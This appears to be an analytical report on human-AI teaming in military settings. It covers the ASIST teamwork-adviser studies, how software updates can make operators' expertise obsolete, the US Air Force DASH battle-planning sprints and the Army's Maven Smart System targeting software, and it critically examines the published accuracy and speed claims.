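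In the programme's third study, teams of three played a game in which they searched a partly collapsed building for casualties. An engineer cleared rubble, a medic diagnosed injuries, and a transporter, who moved fastest, carried people out. Each team played two 17-minute missions. The researchers divided 111 teams among eight conditions: six AI advisers from different laboratories, a human adviser and no adviser. The AI advisers monitored the game and sent text messages.

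Advice had little visible benefit in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023), where even teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with none. The 13 teams with the researchers' own AI adviser had the lowest scores, though they did best on a measure of collective effort. They had also done worse on earlier tests of gaming skill. This AI adviser sent fewer messages than any other adviser and had no model of the rescue task, and its designers admit to "significant guesswork" in building its model of teamwork.

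Pynadath and colleagues also looked at what happened after individual messages. When the adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. They take this as a sign that the message worked. But the adviser sent it when the problem was already bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. The result could also be chance, since 18 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about one time in eight. A general reminder to help teammates was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20 missions.

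The content of the messages may have mattered more than their number. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages from all six AI advisers by type and compared each team's mix with its score in the second mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as the location of a casualty | 3.2% | +0.32 |
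| Updates on the mission's progress | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Praise and encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, which may well have been distracting. But Williams and colleagues go too far in saying that encouragement harmed performance, because they did not vary the messages at random. The advisers that sent the most encouragement may have had weaker teams or other faults.

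Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalysed the same study using only transcripts of what the players said. They sorted the missions into eight conversation patterns, with average scores ranging from 421 to 635. All six AI advisers significantly changed how teams moved between these patterns compared with having no adviser, but the human adviser did not. Conversation in the first tenth of a mission predicted its overall pattern correctly 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common pattern. An adviser could therefore spot a struggling team early, though it would still need to know what advice to give.

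Teams without an adviser seemed to do best. Of their 28 missions, 16 fell into the three highest-scoring patterns and five into the three lowest. For the adviser built by Pynadath and colleagues, the figures were nine and 13. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues say this is because the stronger teams happened to end up without an adviser, and the gaming tests give some support for this for the weakest group. However, the patterns come from conversations that took place while the advisers were already sending messages, so we can't tell from them whether a team started out weak or the advice made it weak. In the reanalysis, the adviser built by Pynadath and colleagues also had the best net effect, with 32.5% of its messages followed by a move to a better pattern and 20% by a move to a worse one. But its teams had the most room to improve, and two people who worked on the reanalysis had helped to build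 it.

The fourth study used a bomb disposal task. Players needed tools in three colours to defuse the bombs but could each carry only two, so they had to coordinate. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 missions by 276 people, who worked in teams of three with one of two AI advisers. It found no clear improvement over what might be expected from people alone. Teams that scored higher thought better of their teamwork, but their score made no difference to how they rated the adviser, possibly because they did not regard it as part of the team.

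Researchers disagree about which teams the advisers helped. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, an article by members of the programme, reports that the advisers significantly improved performance in the rescue missions, particularly for teams with less potential. The bomb-disposal paper suggests that they mainly helped teams with more potential. Both could be true of different tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with the finding that human advice also did not help.

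The tasks may have been part of the problem. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that teams and advisers could complete them, perhaps optimally, without reasoning about each other's minds. If so, the experiments could not show whether an adviser with good social reasoning is useful. *Socratic* (2025), which had a narrower aim, describes an AI coach for a person working with a robot. The coach used a model of teamwork learned from earlier participants in the same tasks. For one task, its designers set a penalty for each interruption so that it would speak only when the expected benefit was large enough. With such a penalty, an adviser would have had a reason not to send the same encouragement 38 times.

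### When an update makes the user's knowledge out of date

ASIST's bomb-disposal advisers did not retain information about players from one mission to the next. The average participant played 16 missions and one played 131, but experienced players got the same sort of advice as beginners. Teams also did not improve steadily with practice. Those on their second to tenth mission together scored lower than new teams, and those with more than ten scored about the same as new teams. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* recommends that future advisers learn from experience with their teammates.

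But when a machine keeps learning, its users' knowledge of it goes out of date. Suppose a warship's software classifies 1,000 contacts, of which 150 are small and slow. It gets the other 850 right but is wrong about 100 of the slow ones. The watch officer has learned this, so she reverses its classification of every slow contact and accepts the rest. An update then improves the software on slow contacts but introduces some mistakes elsewhere. If she carries on as before, she will reverse more correct classifications and accept the new mistakes.

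| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Software right on 150 slow contacts | 50 | 140 |
| Software right on 850 other contacts | 850 | 800 |
| Software's accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Officer's accuracy, using her old rule | 95% | 81% |

The team performs much worse even though the software has improved. The officer now rejects 140 correct verdicts on slow contacts and misses 50 errors in cases she has learned not to check. A newcomer who accepted every verdict would be right 94% of the time, so the officer's experience makes her less accurate.

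In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a civilian study, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that an update could make an AI more accurate and still reduce its users' performance, if the AI made new errors where they had learned to rely on it. On three prediction tasks, ordinary retraining did not reliably avoid such errors. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors on cases the old version handled correctly. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, but the trade-off may be worthwhile when crews have no time to retrain.

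Maathuis and Cools's model leaves out the possibility that a change in the machine could make a person's expertise obsolete. In its equations, that expertise grows with feedback from the machine and falls only with workload.

The problem is hardest with software that changes continuously, because there is no release date on which to brief the crew. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues describe a Canadian system of this kind for assessing ships in Arctic waters. It learns operators' decision patterns and adjusts its recommendations as they give feedback. A second model estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the first is to be right in each case, and the system can act alone when the estimate is above a set threshold.

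A confidence score for each contact could help an operator keep up with changes to the system, since she would not have to rely on her memory of an older version. But the system learns from operators' judgements. If its correctness is also measured against those judgements, a high score may mean only that the system predicts she will agree. If she and her colleagues share a mistaken belief about a type of vessel, the system could learn the mistake and give it a high score.

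## Air Force trials of machine-made battle plans

Scoring a battle plan is harder than checking whether software has correctly labeled a ship as hostile or harmless, because several different plans may work and a plan that looks complete may fail on one overlooked detail. In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in which software teams built tools for battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In the third, the best tool's plans were workable about twice as often as the plans people wrote, and took a small fraction of the time to produce. The published results mostly compare software with people, and do not show whether a person working with the software does better than the software alone.

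### How the sprints work

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Its 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in Las Vegas at a site that is unclassified, which makes it easier for companies and allies to take part. Each two-week sprint in 2025 covered one decision from the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how each decision leads to the next. A battle manager decides whether an object should become a target, then picks the best available weapon, then works out what else the operation needs.

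Battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Programmers watch, write software to help, and test it in practice runs where the battle managers point out problems. In the final runs, the battle managers use the new tools on scenarios similar to the first. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) that the aim was to show that the process had improved, not to rank the companies. The Air Force uses the results to write requirements for software it may buy, so a sprint is more like a product workshop than a controlled trial.

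| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Decision | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Which weapon to use against a target | Full course of action, including supporting forces |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
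| Speed | Team decided seven times as fast | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options as human-only teams | No figure |
| Validity | Errors on a par with people's | On a par with people's | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

These are the Air Force's own figures, from three official releases: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). None gives the number of operators who took part or the number of plans each percentage is based on.

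Officials gave different figures for the speed-up in DASH 2. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the same team, said the software took about eight seconds to produce 10 plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. That is 120 times as fast for a set of plans, or 400 times as fast per plan, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 is smaller, but it is the only published speed-up that clearly covers the decisions of people and software together.

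### A plan that looks sound and cannot work

Claude gave the clearest example of a bad recommendation in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, saying that a tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A reviewer could miss this error.

A commander might want an enemy radar destroyed within 40 minutes. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that a complicated task may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them, and that finding all of these is slow. The software finds two combinations in seconds and ranks them.

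| Check | Plan A, ranked first | Plan B, ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Infrared-guided missile | Satellite-guided bomb |
| Time to target | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Fuel | Enough for the return flight | Needs a tanker, which is available |
| Intelligence aircraft and data link | Available | Available |
| Chance of destroying the radar, from the weapons data | 90% | 70% |

Plan A is faster and simpler, but thick cloud covers the target and blocks the radar's heat, which the missile's seeker has to detect. The plan's true chance of success is therefore close to zero. It seems more likely to succeed than the alternative because its 90% estimate assumed a clear sky.

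Every entry for Plan A in the table is accurate. The battle manager could confirm the aircraft's position, its fuel and the data link, and still approve a useless strike, because the table has no row for the factor that makes it useless. The DASH 2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which one battle manager said increased his confidence. For Plan A, those reasons would be true but would make the useless strike more convincing.

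### Officials' accounts of the errors

In its release on DASH 2, the Department of War rated the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Colonel Jonathan Zall, who devised the Transformational Model, said in the release that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical". Claude was more cautious when he spoke to reporters in September 2025. He said the software had produced more plans faster, but "they weren't necessarily completely viable", and a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

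Both accounts may be correct, since software can match people's error rate and still often be wrong. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, although a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The release doesn't include an error rate for people. Even if the rates were equal, the errors would not necessarily be equally dangerous. Breaking Defense pointed out that Claude was describing subtle errors, which take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

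Officials also gave different reasons for the errors. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in enough checks. Finney said that in some experiments the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables, which a person would consider automatically. Mohan, who had seen tools give inaccurate results and fail to recognise a message, thought the Air Force could organise its data better. Longer development would help with the first problem, but it would do little about the other two unless the Air Force also supplied more complete and better organised data.

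The best tool's score of 97% in DASH 3 does not show that it would have rejected Plan A. Finney told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that weather was a key focus of the sprint. But according to Henley's 2026 release, the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects manually, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A closed airfield is easier to plan around than cloud between a weapon and its target, because somebody has already worked out what the weather means for the operation.

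Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. The release defines these as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which would seem to include the 3% of the best tool's plans that were not viable. He may have meant only that the software did not make up facts. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her comment suggests that people had to finish some of the plans, but the release does not say whether an unfinished plan counted as viable.

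### What the scores of 97% and 48% compare

The comparison is between the best tool's score, 97%, and people's typical performance, 48%. The release includes neither an average for the seven software teams nor a score for the best human crew. Choosing the best tool after the scores are in overstates how good it is. If seven tools each had an 80% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would typically be about 90% by luck alone. This effect makes the gap look larger than it is, though it could hardly explain the whole gap unless the judges scored very few plans.

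The task was also hard for the people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the Air Force deliberately took operators "outside of their comfort zone" and gave them one hour to solve problems that involved several military services. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered details.

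The software had the same briefing as the crews and, like them, no experience. But the company with the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use in advance. The tool's score therefore reflects a good deal of human work done outside the hour. A force could do the same work before a real operation if its data were well organised. Neither the crews nor the software had the classified data and networks that real operations use.

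The Air Force, which sponsored the experiment and had its own software team in it, judged which plans were viable. Neither the release nor the press coverage gives the criteria or shows whether the judges knew which plans came from software. These details matter because a machine's plan may look more complete than one a tired crew wrote in 19 minutes, and a judge who knew where a plan came from might mark it up or down.

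The result is still good evidence that a well-prepared tool can write better plans than crews facing an unfamiliar problem under pressure, and many crews would be in that position in a large war. It is much weaker evidence that a tool can outperform experienced joint planners. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Whether a team beats its better member

Measuring what teaming adds requires scores for people alone, the software alone and the two together on the same kind of problem. At most two of these three scores have been published for DASH. The final runs of DASH 2 compared human-only crews with crews that had software, but the published figures for speed, quantity and accuracy describe the software's output. The DASH 3 figures also compare machine-made plans with human ones.

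Some of the crews' improvement in DASH 1 may also have come from practice, because they did the baseline first and then used the tools on a similar scenario. An experimenter could check this by having half the crews start with the software, or by giving some crews a second run without it.

The standard benchmark for whether people and AI do better together is a review of civilian research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one task, detecting fake reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy was lower when people made the final decision.

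The two standards could lead to different conclusions about DASH 3. If a crew using the best tool had produced viable plans 90% of the time, it would have done far better than the 48% crews managed without software, and the Air Force could fairly have called the software a success. But fewer of the plans would have been viable than if the software had worked alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to succeed where people outperformed AI on their own, and in tasks that involved creating content. DASH 3 meets the second condition, since writing a plan is creative work, but not the first. The Air Force also insists on leaving the final choice to people, and that choice is more like judging reviews than writing them. The experiments in the review used older software, so its averages are a poor guide to what current tools can do, but they are a reason not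 to assume that a person's approval improves a plan. The Air Force may have other good reasons to require that approval, including responsibility for the use of force.

Some later evidence is more favourable to combining people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. The accounts of DASH suggest that this could happen in planning too. People forgot details in the briefing, but the best software did not. Software overlooked weather, which a person would normally consider. But strike plans are harder to pool than diagnoses, because half of one plan and half of another may make no sense together. The nearest equivalent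 would be for the software to write the plan and a person to check any factors the software has no data on.

### From writing plans to choosing among them

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who tried to read all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so she can look only at the top of the list. The software ranks the solutions by the commander's intent and the current situation, and this ranking is its most important step because it determines which solutions she sees.

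Ohlund describes this arrangement as having a human "on the loop". The computer makes, sorts and ranks the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. (The term more often refers to supervising a system like Patriot in automatic mode.) Experienced people don't usually work this way because, like Klein's fire commanders, they seldom compare options. A battle manager with a ranked list may also act on the first plausible idea, but that idea now comes from the software.

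A long list does have one real advantage. In the reliance formula, an officer who rejected good advice lost a right answer, whereas a battle manager who rejects a good plan can take the next one. Suppose that 70% of the plans are valid and that she works down the list until one passes her check. If she passes 60% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones, the plan she ends up with is valid with probability

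(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.875.

She has rejected many good plans, but she has lost only time by doing so, and she does much better than if she had accepted the first plan on the list.

However, the calculation assumes that the plans fail independently. If every plan on the list relies on an infrared weapon and the sky is overcast, they all have the same flaw. If each check takes 30 seconds, she can check six plans in her three minutes. With a 20% chance of passing each bad plan, she has about a 74% chance of accepting one of them. She would do better to stop checking and ask what the plans have in common.

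Many of the invalid recommendations from at least one tool appear to have shared a flaw. If a single correction would have raised the tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, one fault caused roughly two-thirds or more of the invalid ones. Three plans from three people may therefore offer more real choice than 300 from one algorithm, if the people do not all make the same mistake.

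A list is most useful when it includes something the battle manager would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that, to investigate a contact, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. So he is least able to check the suggestions that add most to his own ideas. A tool could help by listing each plan's assumptions, such as a clear sky or a satellite passing overhead at the right time, and by grouping plans that share an assumption.

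### Chained tools in 2026

Writing a course of action is one of the 13 battle-management decisions. In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the tools in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH) that covered the three decisions from the previous year. Six companies and a military team took part, and Space Force personnel worked with Air Force battle managers. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), each simulation linked three tools from different companies. The first recommended an action against a target, the second ranked the capabilities that could carry it out, and the third added the supporting forces.

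Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, about 91% of plans would pass through all three without an error. The figure would fall to about 67% over 13 decisions. People or later tools might catch some errors, but a later tool could also build a careful plan around the wrong target.

The chain's common interface looks the same whichever company's software is running behind it. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, presents this as a benefit to operators, and it probably makes the tools easier to use. But it may also make it harder for a battle manager to learn that one company's tool is weak on weather and another's on fuel. The Air Force wants to be able to swap in a better tool at any time. If it does so without telling operators, their experience could become out of date, just as it could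 after an update.

The published evidence from MASH is mostly about speed. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had spent 50 minutes to an hour on one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six with the tool. The team had also had a week of practice by then. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

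That month the Air Force held another DASH, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. The teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software assessed the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools in real time, so operators and programmers could compare them immediately. The release gives no figures for validity.

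Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". These problems are more realistic, but they make a score like 97% harder to interpret. Judges can agree that an infrared missile will not work through cloud, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a plan takes too much risk with a tanker or uses up missiles needed the next day. To score these plans, the Air Force would need several judges who did not know whether a person or a machine had written each one, and it would have to publish how often the judges agreed.

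## The 18th Airborne Corps and the Maven Smart System

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has been adapting the same targeting software since 2020, whereas the Air Force's software teams had two weeks to build each planning tool. The corps is a headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice. Its software, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, marks possible targets in satellite and drone images and helps soldiers pass them to artillery units. The corps improved it through repeated exercises in which soldiers and engineers worked side by side. Those exercises also led to a widely repeated claim that about 20 people had matched a team of 2,000 from the Iraq War, but the two groups probably did different jobs.

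### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The project first served intelligence analysts, but its director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence with operations. He found allies in General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its artillery specialist. The corps's exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in its headquarters basement, according to the US Department of War.

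That summer, soldiers tried the idea with a real weapon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers studied the images and agreed, the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher, which fired.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews and a visit to an exercise in June 2023. The corps practised the whole targeting process, in which soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out any they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign them to units that can fire. Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with live rounds.

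The software changed on a 90-day cycle to match the exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a change had worked. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, and the programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. At least 21 companies took part. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted which features frustrated them. Some Palantir engineers also went with the corps on deployments. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by the platform's development milestones.

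Some soldiers thought at first that AI was useless for artillery. With experience, their doubts became more specific, as Lee and See recommend. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with its developers to improve it. They also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. The cycle should also help when updates make users' knowledge out of date, since a unit can try each new version in an exercise before having to depend on it.

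Probasco's evidence comes mostly from people who worked on the project, and the corps provided data and access under a formal agreement. The paper doesn't report how often soldiers switched off an algorithm that was working properly, and it doesn't compare the corps with a unit that received the same software without the engineers.

### One target from detection to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. The table shows the launcher's path through the targeting process. It draws on Probasco's account and on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

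| Step | Before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the launcher | Analysts search the images themselves and leave many unseen | Software draws a yellow box around it |
| Confirming it | An analyst gathers radar, signals and video from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts | A soldier accepts or rejects the label, with data from other sensors on the same map |
| Choosing a weapon | Staff work out by hand which unit could hit it | Software ranks the available weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and a person picks one |
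| Getting approval | Staff pass the request up the chain of command by hand | The request goes up the chain inside the software |
| Checking the result | Analysts look for new images and report separately | Soldiers watch the strike and store the damage assessment in the same system |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A targeting cell can now go from detection to strike in minutes instead of hours, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, relaying a WIRED investigation.

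The software therefore saves time mostly on clerical work. A person still has to decide whether the object is a launcher, whether the corps may lawfully attack it and whether it is worth a rocket. But the software influences those decisions too, since the soldier's judgment is likely to start from the yellow box.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, each selecting or dismissing a target. At that rate, a team of twenty could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people checked it. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the intelligence agency responsible for much of Maven, has since said the system can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That is much easier to achieve, because software can produce recommendations faster than people can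 consider them.

### Detection accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson, who reported in Bloomberg Businessweek in early 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Officials quoted by Newswav said Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in deserts, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's later book on the project, adds that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, few of which would have shown a tank without a turret.

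These figures are old, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published newer ones. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically but gives no figure. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, once gave the system a "C".

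The early percentages also don't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed tanks, which a commander would need to know. A soldier who checks every yellow box can remove a false alarm, but she will not see a tank that has no box around it. Software that misses many tanks may still find more than people would, because people can look at so few of the images. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The misses become dangerous when automation bias leads a staff to assume an unmarked area is empty.

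### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq War, which had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The paper cites no source for either number and doesn't define performance, which could mean speed, accuracy or the number of targets. A 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that published Probasco's paper, repeats the comparison and cites only that paper. CSIS quotes the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's gains.

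The figure of 2,000 appears to come from the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, where the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists 1,966 people on 21 March 2003. But that count covers the entire centre, which ran the whole air campaign. According to a US Air Force article, the staff picked targets, chose aircraft and munitions, planned how to overcome Iraqi air defences and routed hundreds of aircraft at a time. They handled 41,404 sorties in 30 days.

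Urgent targets were a small part of this work. A dedicated team looked for missile launchers and other high-priority mobile targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*. Aircraft flew 156 missions against the targets commanders considered most urgent and 686 against other fleeting targets, about 28 a day in total.

If the 2,000 were the centre's whole staff, the claim compares one corps's targeting cell with an air headquarters where most people did jobs that the corps's 20 did not. The figure of 20 also excludes the engineers who maintained the software and the people who labelled its training images. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the staff of 2003 were fighting a war. A fairer test would give the same targets to two cells of equal size, one with Maven and one without.

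Cukor's estimate is another reason for doubt. If 2,000 people spent 97% of their time gathering data and software took over all of that gathering, the remaining work would still need 60 people.

The claim has grown as people have repeated it. Probasco's "staff members" became 2,000 "intelligence officers" in an interview with Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, quoted in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Tech Brew called them intelligence analysts and applied the cut to 20 people to the war with Iran. O'Callaghan himself has given a more modest ratio, which is easier to believe. He said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, citing The Economist.

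### Puzzles and mysteries

Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel at the US Army War College, watched the corps's experiments over four years. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), he instead concludes that AI changed what the staff did, as well as how fast they did it. Machines increasingly assemble the picture of the battlefield, leaving people to interpret it and decide how much risk to accept.

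He illustrates this with a group of enemy armoured vehicles in a valley. A model flags them because they are too widely spread for a defensive position and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be guarding something valuable such as an air-defence battery. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it revises its analysis as data arrive. In the data-frame model's terms, the machine finds the anomaly and the people look for a frame. Pfaff argues that without AI, separate staff sections would have had to piece the evidence together by hand and might have dismissed the anomaly. He concedes that his description of the older method is "an intentional straw man", so the real difference is probably smaller.

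Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data and computing power can help people find. More data will not necessarily resolve mysteries, such as what an enemy intends or how he will adapt. Pfaff would give machines most of the work on puzzles and have them support people's judgement on mysteries by pointing out patterns and contradictions.

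The distinction affects what can justify trust. Soldiers can base their trust in a tank classifier on its record, because they can check its labels against the images, count its mistakes and retrain it. Nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, and the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Pfaff's example of such a coincidence is a classifier that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow in the background.

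Pfaff also cites a warning from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, which is similar to Hawley's warning about Patriot.

### Three kinds of fit

Pfaff therefore proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures by how well it fits its environment, an idea taken from biology. A mosquito has very limited thought, but it can sense what it needs and detect threats, which is enough to survive. Pfaff (2026) remarks in *From Reliability to Fit*, a shorter version of the argument, that predators need to catch only enough prey to live. By this standard, a headquarters does not have to be right every time, as long as it understands and adapts better than its enemy does.

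Representational fit depends on whether the system shows the situation accurately, in useful detail and with its uncertainty visible. The large screens on the *Vincennes* would have had poor fit because they showed a mistaken label and no live altitude. Fit also depends on the risks of gathering the information. A command post with an excellent map has poor fit if the signals it sends to update the map give away its position.

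For the detection of anomalies, Pfaff suggests a standard measure called the F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of alerts that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real anomalies that produce an alert:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If there are 50 real anomalies and the system raises 60 alerts, of which 40 are real, then *P* is 0.67, *R* is 0.80 and the F1 score is about 0.73.

Inferential fit concerns the quality of explanations. Pfaff would have the staff list competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. For the vehicles in the valley, a hypothetical scoring system could give an explanation 1 point for each piece of evidence it accounts for, 0 for each piece it neither explains nor contradicts, and −1 for each piece it conflicts with.

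| Evidence | Routine move | Feint | Guarding an air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, irregular spacing | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| No supply trucks following | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal from an air-defence radar | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The staff can reject the routine move as an explanation but cannot choose between the other two. Pfaff allows them to give some evidence more weight, and if they count the radar signal twice, the air-defence explanation leads 3 to 2. They would then check whether it fitted what they knew of the enemy's doctrine and the wider campaign, whether it took account of what was changing, and whether it was strong enough to act on, given the commander's attitude to risk. But their answer depends heavily on how they weight the signal, and an enemy who wanted them to believe a battery was there could park a transmitter in the valley.

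Adaptive fit, the third kind, covers the resulting decisions and how the system learns from them. Suppose the commander strikes the supposed battery and later images show wooden decoys. With good adaptive fit, the staff and the software would give less weight to lone radar signals and reconsider other explanations for similar formations. The staff might also ask whether destroying air defences was still the right goal. If adaptive fit were poor, the staff and the software would record the decoys as a destroyed battery and move on to the next target.

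### Measuring fit before a war

Representational fit is the easiest to test in peacetime. The corps can put known targets on a range, wait for snow or cut the network's bandwidth, and count how many the staff find. It already does some of this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises.

Exercises could also measure inferential fit better than Pfaff's account suggests. Officers who play the enemy can write down their intentions beforehand, which turns a mystery into a puzzle whose answer the umpires know. The umpires can then see whether the staff, using their software, reach the right explanation and how long they hold on to a wrong one. But the officers playing the enemy usually come from the same army as the staff, and may deceive in ways their colleagues expect.

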